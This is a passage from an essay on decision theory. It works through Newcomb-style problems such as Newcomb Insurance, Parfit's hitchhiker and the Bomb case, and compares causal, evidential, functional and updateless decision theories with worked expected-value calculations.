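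Yudkowsky answers that time-invariance should depend on the outcome the agent experiences. McClennen's game may fail that test, since Row may need visible proof of Column's commitment, but Newcomb's problem passes because the predictor needs no proof. The causalist will object that people who commit early cause the million to be there, while people who decide late to take one box only find it there. Yudkowsky admits that his argument largely restates the original disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers, and he does not press it further. The causalist's objection therefore seems to hold unless one already accepts that outcomes alone should settle the matter.

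### Newcomb's Soda

EDT has a similar difficulty. In a problem Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, the agent is about to take part in a clinical trial. Half of the subjects drink a Chocolate Soda, which gives them a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink a Vanilla Soda, which does the same for vanilla. No subject knows which soda she drank, and the desire is unconscious, so she can detect it only by seeing which ice cream she picks. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda later receives $1,000,000. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavor of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

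Suppose that she can commit herself to a flavour before she drinks. Her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get, so each soda keeps its probability of one half:

Commit to vanilla = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Commit to chocolate = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

If she makes no commitment and chooses in front of the ice cream, her choice is evidence about the soda:

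V(vanilla) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

V(chocolate) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

A follower of EDT therefore prefers in advance to eat vanilla, and would pay up to $1,000 to make sure she does, but when the time comes she chooses chocolate. Her choice of ice cream has no effect on which soda she drank, and vanilla earns her an extra $1,000 whether she settled on it last week or a second ago. A follower of CDT chooses vanilla both in advance and when the time comes.

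An evidential decision theorist can say that the early and late decisions differ because they provide different evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the causal decision theorist's excuse that the two decisions have different effects. This argument doesn't show that either theory is at fault, but it makes it hard to fault only one of them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make the same point with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Before seeing the contents, a follower of EDT would pay to commit herself to taking one box, since the commitment is evidence that the million will be there. Once she sees what is in both boxes, her choice provides no further evidence about their contents, so she takes both. They conclude that it would be hypocritical for an evidential decision theorist to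 condemn CDT for changing its advice in the original problem.

Yudkowsky also tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three would take one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate. Four people are too few to prove much, but the three one-boxers chose on the spot what they would have wanted to commit themselves to, and neither CDT nor EDT gives the combination of one box and vanilla.

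### Wishing for a different decision theory

Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim that is harder for causalists to deny. An agent is reflectively inconsistent if, by the standards of her own decision theory, she wishes she used a different one. Suppose a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem and can either keep her present decision rule or add an exception that makes her take one box in that problem. CDT recommends adding the exception, for the same reason that it recommends cultivating a disposition to one-box. She is reflectively inconsistent if she prefers this change to keeping her rule, even if she doesn't think it is the best possible change.

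According to Yudkowsky, every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes that her later self would use a different decision rule. The reverse does not hold, and he gives the example of a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Any sensible parent would rewrite her decision rule if she could. Her willingness to do so is not evidence against the original rule, since the superintelligence rewards a particular way of thinking.

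He therefore counts reflective inconsistency as a fault only when the problem is fair, meaning that the payoff depends on what the agent chooses or would choose, not on how she reaches that choice. Newcomb's problem is fair without Nozick's rule about agents who toss coins, because the predictor then rewards everyone who will take one box, including someone who does so because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet. A causalist may prefer a stricter standard, that an agent's payoff should depend only on acts she has already performed. Newcomb's problem fails that standard because the predictor fills the box before she acts.

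James Joyce, a prominent causal decision theorist, defended CDT in 1999 with a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes. Irene is rich after refusing the $1,000, while Rachel took it and is not. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does, but denies that this makes her choice a mistake, because she envies only the options that Irene had.

Joyce thus accepts the wish and denies that it reveals a fault. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel wishes only that she were someone who takes one box, not that she had Irene's genes, upbringing or reasons. This weakens the comparison between Irene's good fortune and a lucky inheritance, because Irene's options depended only on how she was going to choose. Rachel can still give Lewis's answer, that those options were unavailable to her by the time she chose. An agent who didn't want to be rich at the expense of her principles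 would not share Rachel's regret. Yudkowsky allows for such a person, who values clear thinking so highly that no bribe could make her change her rule, but he calls her consistency trivial.

### Newcomb Insurance

Rachel's regret does not leave her worse off. A more serious objection to CDT would be that it leads an agent to make a series of choices that she knows to be worse than another series open to her. Arif Ahmed constructed such a problem, Newcomb Insurance, in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. It has two stages. In the first, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. In the second, before anyone opens the opaque box, she has to bet on whether the predictor was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair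 if the predictor is right 75% of the time, and she knows that it is right more often than that.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser starts with the second stage. Whatever she does in the first, she will then think the predictor was probably right, so she will bet that it was. She then considers the first stage with that bet in mind. If she is confident that the predictor expected her to take one box, under CDT she should take one box and get $125 rather than $25. If she is confident that it expected her to take two, she should take both and get $25 rather than lose $75.

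She therefore carries out the plan in the first or third row. Yet the fourth row is $50 better than the first whatever the predictor expected, and the second is $50 better than the third. Two-boxers say that nobody should choose an act when she knows an alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed argued that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, where CDT violates it.

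Schwarz rejects the extension to sequences in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Under the principle for single acts, the agent should make the most of her present situation, in which she controls only her present choice. She should treat her later choices as if another person were going to make them. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had kept silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the agent in the first stage cannot bring about "two boxes, bet that it was wrong", because she knows that she will bet the other way.

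Schwarz denies that any of her preferences has reversed, though she may seem to change her mind about the bet, since both undominated plans include betting that the predictor was wrong and she ends up betting that it was right. In the first stage she knows that she will take one box, and given that, she already prefers to bet that the predictor was right. In both stages she would prefer the combination of taking two boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong, but by the second stage it is too late to take both boxes.

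This is consistent, though Schwarz himself finds part of it strange. Nothing relevant happens between the two stages, yet CDT lets her carry out step by step a plan that it would rule out if she made both choices at once. The causalist reply to the original charge relied on the forecast coming between the early decision and the late one. Here the forecast comes before both stages, so Schwarz has to rely on the narrower point that an agent doesn't directly control her own later choices.

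*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends CDT differently, arguing that no ordinary predictor could set up Newcomb Insurance. Neal thinks someone could set up the standard Newcomb's problem with modest accuracy by collecting statistics on how different kinds of people choose. Newcomb Insurance is harder because many thoughtful participants will never settle on a plan. Someone who leans towards two boxes comes to believe the predictor expected that, which makes taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong look better. If she then leans towards one box, she comes to believe the predictor expected one, and taking two boxes and betting that it was wrong looks better again.

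Neal's example gives the participant a button that switches her provisional choice between one box and two. A timer makes the choice final at a moment she cannot foresee exactly. She presses the button whenever the other choice looks better and spends about half the time on each, so her final choice is effectively random. It is doubtful that she could know this about herself and still believe, as the problem requires, that the predictor is more than 75% likely to be right about her.

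Neal allows that a predictor might succeed by accurately simulating a participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. The participant could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. In the standard problem, she would have a causal reason to take one box, because her choice might determine what goes into it. Neal argues that in Newcomb Insurance, CDT and EDT would eventually agree on the sensible decision.

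His objection is more convincing for someone who chooses among whole plans than for the sophisticated chooser, who expects to bet that the predictor was right. Leaning towards either number of boxes therefore strengthens her reason to take that number. Neal grants that this looks stable, but he doubts that a careful thinker would let her decision depend on her first guess about the prediction.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

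Oesterheld and Conitzer's problem has the same instability, but it costs the CDT agent money in a single decision. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe the prediction is 75% accurate.

Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 with a probability of only 25%. On average he loses $0.25:

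0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore tells him to buy nothing. CDT tells him to buy a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to take the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to take neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. By CDT's reckoning, that box is worth at least:

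0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He buys it, and as soon as he has paid he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller might try to turn this into a certain profit by charging a small fee to take the box back. That doesn't work if the buyer knows about the offer in advance. He foresees that he will regret the purchase and return the box, so he does not buy it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the extra offer first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will not offer them. He cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, and he knows that he will buy one of the boxes then. On Monday he assigns that purchase an expected value of −$0.25, so if he follows CDT, he pays the $0.20 to avoid it. He has then lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both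 offers. Because the loss comes from the Tuesday choice he foresees, he would pay even if he followed EDT on Monday, provided that he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

A causalist can't explain this disagreement between Monday and Tuesday the way she explains Newcomb's problem, where an agent who decides early can still influence the forecast. By Monday, the forecast has already been made. Deciding to buy nothing would not affect the boxes on either day, and the buyer learns nothing about them in between, so time-invariance holds even by causalist standards. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the two perspectives differ only because CDT treats the agent's present choice differently from her past and future choices.

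Some causalists will answer that nobody could predict a buyer who follows CDT, since he can try to outguess the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes and still profit. At 55% accuracy, that is any amount between $2 and about $2.22. They also cite a computer program that had played some 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

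A buyer with a coin that the seller cannot predict could make money on the original terms. But under CDT he never strictly prefers to toss it, and the seller could empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause him a loss, so under CDT he would pick a box himself.

A causalist can also give Schwarz's reply to Ahmed, that on Monday the buyer controls only whether he opts out, and he does the best he can given what he will do on Tuesday. This explains why Monday's payment makes sense, but it does not help with Tuesday's purchase, which involves only one choice. To defend the purchase, a causalist has to say that $0.50 was the right estimate when the buyer chose, even though the buyer knew he would abandon it as soon as he had paid.

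Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who entertains several sets of probabilities for the boxes, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he buys nothing and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This repair keeps the dominance argument, but only by giving up the assumption that the agent has a single probability for each state.

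### Choosing whole plans

If the trouble is that the buyer's preferences on Monday and Tuesday conflict, he might avoid it by choosing once for both days. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this approach policy-CDT. On Tuesday, the buyer follows the policy he would have committed to on Monday if he could have. His four possible policies are to opt out, buy the first box, buy the second box, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is $0.20 better than opting out whatever the boxes contain, so under policy-CDT he never opts out and avoids the certain loss. He still faces the expected loss, because the forecast was made before Monday's choice and buying one of the boxes is therefore still the best policy by CDT's standard.

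The answer also depends on when the policy starts. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT requires her to follow the policy she would have wanted before her first decision, she takes one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision is on Saturday and she takes both boxes. It is unclear why a decision about a peppermint should change what she does in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise another difficulty with a version in which the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to opt out. The couple share a bank account, their beliefs and a decision theory, but they still lose $0.20. It is unclear whether the buyer's policy should cover his wife's decision.

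In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz asks when an agent should carry out the plan she would choose. He calls a plan choosable if she could rationally pick it from all the possible plans, and implementable if she could rationally perform each of its acts when the time came. Even if her basic desires are stable and she learns nothing relevant along the way, whether every choosable plan is implementable depends on the form of CDT. On most forms, she may choose an option only if it still looks best once she assumes she will choose it. What Schwarz calls permissive CDT allows any option that passes this test, while best-equilibrium CDT, which he favours, allows only the most valuable of these options.

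He tests them on Newcomb Insurance with a coin. In the first stage, the agent may let a coin decide between one box and two. The predictor foresees her choice perfectly, but not how the coin will land. If she chooses a whole plan, the only one that passes the test is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. With an even chance that the opaque box is full, this plan is worth $75. If she takes the stages separately, under best-equilibrium CDT she should take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which gives her $125. The only choosable plan is therefore not implementable, and binding herself to it would leave her $50 worse off on average.

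More control makes the agent worse off because the predictor responds to it. She can settle on one box if she takes the stages one at a time, and the predictor then rewards her with a full box. She cannot settle on it if she controls both stages at once, because taking two boxes and making the opposite bet would then look better. Schwarz argues that whenever best-equilibrium CDT fails in this way, except perhaps in some unusual cases, control over the whole sequence is a sign that the agent has worse options.

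In another of his examples, an agent gains by changing her mind halfway. She may press one button and later a second, and she is certain that a predictor has foreseen both choices. If it expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If it expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only plan she can choose in advance is to press both, for $10. A plan to press only the first fails, because she would then get $15 rather than $12 by pressing neither. But once she has pressed the first button, she no longer has that option. She can now decide not to press the second, and since the predictor foresaw this, she gets $12.

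The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied to Schwarz with a case in which an agent loses money by changing her mind. She first picks one of three boxes, A, B and C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in order, with A following C. A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with and left it empty. The next box in order contains $100, and the remaining one contains a bill for $100. She is certain that the forecast is right.

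If she picks a box and keeps it, she gets nothing and owes nothing. Yet CDT tells her to exchange it. Let x be her probability that she will keep the box she has picked:

Keep = x × $0 + (1 − x) × (−$100) = $100x − $100

Exchange = x × $100 + (1 − x) × $0 − $60 = $100x − $60

Exchanging looks $40 better for every value of x. She pays the $60 and receives the box that the predictor expected her to end up with, which is empty. She could have picked that box in the first place and kept it.

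Schwarz answered that no choice of a box is rational at the start, so the agent must stay undecided or toss a coin. If the predictor cannot foresee the result, he thinks she should keep the box she gets. If the predictor can foresee it, he agreed that CDT requires her to pay for the exchange, and he called the case "still worrying".

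## Commitment, and theories that act as if committed

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should do once she is standing in front of the boxes, but they agree about what she should do if she can bind herself before the forecast. Schwarz explains in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out the plan. She makes no new decision when the time comes.

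CDT recommends binding oneself to taking one box because this causes the predictor to put the million in, and EDT recommends it because it is strong evidence that the predictor will do so. Yudkowsky imagines that people have evolved the ability to make resolutions and carry them out without reconsidering, which would also help them keep to diets. Every decision theory favours making such a resolution before the forecast, even if followers of CDT later wish they could take both boxes.

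Yudkowsky uses this agreement to answer Nozick's challenge about the man who took up baseball because of what an academic career would indicate about his genes. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Avoiding gum would be good news about one's genes, just as one-boxing is good news about the box. But a follower of CDT who expected to face both problems would bind herself to take one box but not to avoid gum, since no resolution can change her genes. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that they differ only in what the agent can bring about by committing early.

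### Learning of the problem too late

In the standard problem, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has made its prediction. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks people should bind themselves to one-boxing now, in case they ever face the problem.

Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon who fills them has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and puts in the million only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is always right, those who bound themselves to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would have two-boxed get $1,001,000.

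With perfect predictors, binding gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, so it is a good precaution only for someone who thinks she is at least slightly more likely to face the original. A commenter on Schwarz's post thinks the original is far more likely, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. Schwarz replied that such problems might be common if people cared only about money, but that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. The commenter seems right about the frequencies, but the case for binding in advance then depends on which problems happen to be common.

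Binding also does not affect forecasts already made. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that a follower of CDT should change her decision rule for future problems but keep using CDT in any problem already under way. Suppose one predictor scans her on Monday, she changes her rule on Tuesday, and a second predictor scans her on Wednesday. On Thursday, when she faces a set of boxes from each, she takes both boxes from the first predictor and only one from the second. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) adds that she would do this even if the first predictor had foreseen on Monday how she would change on Tuesday. Her new rule could not influence Monday's scan, so CDT gave her no reason to make it cover the first predictor's boxes.

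### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a case in which the predictor offers a rescue instead of money. An agent is stranded in the desert without cash and will die unless a passing driver takes her to town. The driver is selfish and a good judge of character. He will take her only if he expects her to withdraw $100 in town and give it to him. Once they arrive, he cannot make her pay, and they will never meet again.

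Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the driver judges correctly with probability p, whether or not she is someone who would pay. Dying counts as $0. The two policies are worth:

Pay = p × ($1,000,000 − $100) = p × $999,900

Don't pay = (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Paying is the better policy when p is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,900, or about 0.500025.

| Driver's accuracy | Policy of paying | Policy of not paying |
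|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,950 | $500,000 |
| 0.51 | $509,949 | $490,000 |
| 0.9 | $899,910 | $100,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,901 | $10,000 |

The driver's predictions only have to be slightly better than a coin toss, because the ride is worth ten thousand times the fare. His accuracy may also differ between payers and non-payers. Paying is still better if payers are just over 0.01% more likely than non-payers to get a ride, so even a driver who turns almost everyone away can make paying worthwhile.

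A CDT agent who reaches town does not pay. Her life is already safe, so paying would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. An EDT agent does not pay either, because she already knows she is in town, so paying would give her no further evidence about whether she is rescued. If the driver is right 99% of the time, he leaves 99 out of 100 such agents in the desert.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver detects lies, so he reads intentions. As in the toxin puzzle, a naive chooser could get a ride and then not pay, but a sophisticated chooser who follows CDT could not. A driver who judges character can leave both behind, because he predicts what they will finally do.

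In the desert, followers of both CDT and EDT would accept a device that forced them to pay later. Carlsmith imagines the agent strapping on a bomb that will blow off her arm if she doesn't pay. He then asks why her survival should depend on having a bomb when she could learn to make and keep commitments.

### Theories that need no binding

According to several theories, the agent should pay whether or not she has bound herself. Gauthier proposed one in *Morals by Agreement*, which predates the work on assurances described above. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what best serves her interests from that point on. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating, provided that cooperating leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. If people can often tell which disposition someone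 has, constrained maximisers get chances to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, and therefore rational to act as one. Many critics reject the second step, because a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are not worth performing.

Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory extends this approach beyond cooperation. As Schwarz describes theories of this kind, the agent should choose an act if people who do well in her situation are disposed to choose it. Christopher Meacham considered a related theory, cohesive expected utility theory, in which the agent does what she would earlier have wanted to bind herself to do. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent evaluates her options without first revising her probabilities based on what she has observed.

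Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory starts instead from the idea that the agent's decision is the output of an abstract computation, which she carries out and which the predictor's model of her may carry out too. Functional decision theory (FDT) develops this idea. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one displays 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, so will the other. A follower of FDT therefore does not consider taking both boxes while an accurate model of her takes one. When she imagines deciding differently, she also imagines the predictor making a different forecast.

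This gives FDT its own answer to Nozick's challenge. A predictor models the agent's reasoning and a gene does not, so when the agent imagines deciding differently, she has reason to imagine a different prediction but not different genes. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and chewing the gum, and the agent does not need to think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

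MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a formal account of how these theories differ from CDT. Let D be the agent's act, O what she observes and U her utility. An agent who follows CDT and has observed o chooses the act d that maximises:

E[U | do(D = d), O = o]

Here E is the expected value, and do(D = d) means that she imagines someone setting her act to d from outside, which changes only what the act causes. An agent who chooses a policy instead considers rules that assign an act to every possible observation. She picks the rule π that maximises:

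E[U | do(policy = π)]

She then does whatever π prescribes for o. Her observation determines which part of the rule she carries out, but does not affect which rule she chooses.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem separates the two methods. Suppose the predictor, who fills the box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, is right about this 99% of the time. She has four policies:

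| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The first policy is best. Someone who chooses an act after seeing the million compares only $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both boxes. CDT and EDT therefore lead to the third policy, and their followers usually find the box empty.

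Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. Reaching town corresponds to finding the box full, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of the framing, or because people object to cheating someone who has saved their life. Carlsmith, who is happy to pay, suggests a version of the hitchhiker's problem that removes gratitude. The driver is a mean and unconscious machine that wants the agent to burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before the agent reaches the cash machine.

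### Two departures from CDT

In the graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use, arrows run from the agent's policy to both her act and the prediction. If she imagines someone setting only her act, the act no longer depends on her policy, and the prediction stays the same. If she imagines changing her policy instead, the prediction changes too. When the boxes are transparent, she must choose a policy and also disregard what she sees, because if she holds fixed her observation that the box is full, changing her policy can no longer affect what is in it.

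FDT also changes the notion of causal dependence. Suppose the agent and a distant copy, running identical source code, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. On a physical notion of causation, changing the agent's policy changes what happens inside her own machine and leaves her copy unaffected. FDT instead uses a logical notion, on which changing her policy changes what the code does wherever it runs, so her copy's choice changes with hers.

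MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes and compare six theories. They call a theory updateless if it disregards observations when choosing a policy.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
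| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box results from disregarding observations and doesn't require an unusual view of causation. A follower of updateless CDT would pay the driver and defect against her twin. Carlsmith thinks that defecting against an exact copy is "totally crazy", and he considers this case the best argument against CDT. If he writes a sentence on his whiteboard, the same sentence appears on his copy's whiteboard light years away. He concludes that in some sense he controls what his copy writes.

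Updateless CDT has a weakness that is easy to miss in the graphs. They place the agent's policy before the prediction, but an agent at the boxes cannot now cause herself to have had a different policy yesterday. She has to reason as if the earlier choice were still open. This is why policy-CDT's answer depended on whether she had decided about a peppermint before the scan.

FDT avoids this difficulty, but it requires knowing what would happen if a piece of code gave a different output everywhere. In principle, we could get the information CDT needs by assigning acts to people at random, and the information EDT needs by watching what happens to people who choose differently. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to get the information FDT needs. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only the correlations between policies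 and outcomes.

### When the cost is visible

Leaving the $1,000 behind and paying the driver both violate a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each of her options would bring should choose the one that brings the most. The principle is very plausible, because it is hard to see what could count in favour of knowingly taking less.

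Carlsmith accepts that it is attractive but warns one-boxers not to rely on it too readily. In his example, the predictor was the agent's great-grandfather, who left the boxes in the attic. She carries the opaque box downstairs, opens it and finds $1,000,000. The $1,000 is still in the attic, and she can go back for it without losing the million. Her situation is now the same as with transparent boxes.

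This is a problem for EDT in particular. Once she has seen the million, going back upstairs is no longer evidence that the box is empty, so EDT recommends it. If her great-grandfather was predicting her final choice, he would have allowed for the second trip and probably left the box empty. EDT's advice to take one box therefore makes her rich only if opening the box ends the offer. Otherwise she needs either a commitment or a theory that disregards what she has seen.

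In MacAskill's Bomb case, the visible loss is far larger. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs a small amount, say $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb. If he had expected her to take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb in it, he would have left it empty. He makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

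CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. FDT and the updateless theories tell her to take the bomb. On the policy of choosing the left-hand box, she dies only if the predictor makes a mistake. With her life again worth $1,000,000, the expected cost is:

10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸

The policy of choosing the right-hand box almost always costs $100. The argument doesn't depend on the predictor's extreme accuracy. At these values, the better policy includes taking the bomb whenever the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 cases.

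Critics regard this as a decisive objection to FDT, because the agent can see the bomb and has nothing left to gain. Defenders reply that someone with this policy almost never sees a bomb, and that judging the policy by its one disastrous case is like judging a bet only by the times it loses. That is a good reason to adopt the policy beforehand, and even a follower of CDT would commit to the left-hand box if she could do so before the forecast. It is much less clear that it gives the agent a reason to take that box and burn to death when the bomb is already there.

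A theory that relies only on the calculation for policies has to treat paying the driver and taking the bomb alike, because the calculation is the same in both cases. Gauthier's test for assurances treats them differently. The hitchhiker who pays is better off than if she had never been disposed to pay, since she is alive and only $100 poorer. Someone who leaves the $1,000 has a million that she would otherwise probably not have had. But the agent who takes the bomb is far worse off than she would have been without the policy, when she would have lost only $100. An agent who applied this test would keep the commitments that had benefited her and drop the one that was about to kill her. A good predictor would foresee this and put the bomb in, so the test would cost her $100, which seems a reasonable price.

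### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* presents objections he had made as a referee for a philosophy journal. He thinks FDT gives "insane recommendations" when someone is already in a bad situation. For example, its followers refuse to pay blackmailers, on the grounds that people who refuse are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz answers that the victim has already been threatened and can't choose not to have been. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

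Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. When two agents both see the million, the one who follows CDT takes both boxes and leaves with more. The follower of CDT also does at least as well when both agents see an empty box. FDT does better only if we also count its effect on which situations people face. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this effect, but he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across many situations, however they came about.

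A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the comparison includes situations that cannot occur. If the predictor never errs, a follower of CDT never sees the million, so it is pointless to ask how much she would make if she did. Schwarz answered that he had been discussing reliable but fallible predictors, with which such situations are rare but possible. The dispute is then about whether to weight all situations equally or by how often agents of each kind reach them. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the second because it measures what people end up with. But choosing that measure already favours judging policies over judging acts.

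Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, concerns FDT's logical notion of dependence. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT would remain childless and be happier.

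The same commenter objected that if every generation reasons identically, each man's choice has to be explained in terms of his own father, and the family could never have started. This objection doesn't remove the problem, because Schwarz did not assume that the father was certain to choose as the son does. Updateless CDT does avoid the problem, because the son's policy has no influence on his father's under a physical notion of causation.

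Schwarz's technical objection is that FDT requires the agent to suppose something impossible. If her decision procedure recommends one box, then the claim that it recommends two is mathematically false. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so she could infer both that the second box would be empty and that it would contain a million. It is also unclear what else she should suppose to be different, such as whether FDT would give different answers in other problems too.

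Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback is that it lacks a good account of such suppositions. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow from unproved conjectures, some of which must be false, and that FDT requires only working out how a predictor's forecast would change. Schwarz suggests a simpler alternative, in which the agent supposes that she is the kind of person who takes one box. Such people are possible, so nothing absurd follows. With this change, FDT would look much more like Fisher's theory.

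Schwarz also thinks many of the cases give us no reason to abandon CDT, because we can change what the agent wants. If the hitchhiker would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $100, CDT tells her to pay. A driver who judges character will see this and rescue her. This is a more natural account of why most people would pay. It does not cover the transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

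### A theory of commitment

One proposal for ending the dispute is to treat FDT and its relatives as theories of commitment. An agent would use CDT or EDT to judge which acts are rational, and a separate theory to judge which commitments it is good to have made. Everyone can agree that the hitchhiker should commit to paying while she is still in the desert. An agent might therefore make one general commitment now, to always do what it would have been good to commit to doing. From then on she would act much like a follower of FDT, without having to believe that she can influence the past or that paying is rational in itself.

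Carlsmith comes close to this view. He writes that everyone agrees that it is better to be the type of person who pays and that the ability to keep commitments is extremely useful. He suspects that the only remaining question is whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that follows from a rational commitment, and he doubts that much depends on the answer.

Part of the disagreement seems to be verbal. A reader asked Carlsmith how someone who has successfully committed herself could violate Guaranteed Payoffs, since she no longer has a decision to make in town. Carlsmith agreed that she could not violate it if commitment removes the choice, but noted that people usually think of keeping a promise as something they choose to do. Schwarz's automaton has no choice to make in town, but a resolute chooser does, so she can still ask there whether she has any reason to pay.

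The proposal does not settle what an agent should do if she has made no commitment. Suppose a driver gives a ride to a hitchhiker who has never thought about any of this, because the driver judges that she would pay. In town, she reads about CDT and FDT for the first time and must decide whether to hand over $100. The theories give her different answers. A general commitment made today also does not cover predictions made before today. Supporters reply that hardly anyone has been predicted in such detail, which is probably true of humans.

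### Whose commitments bind

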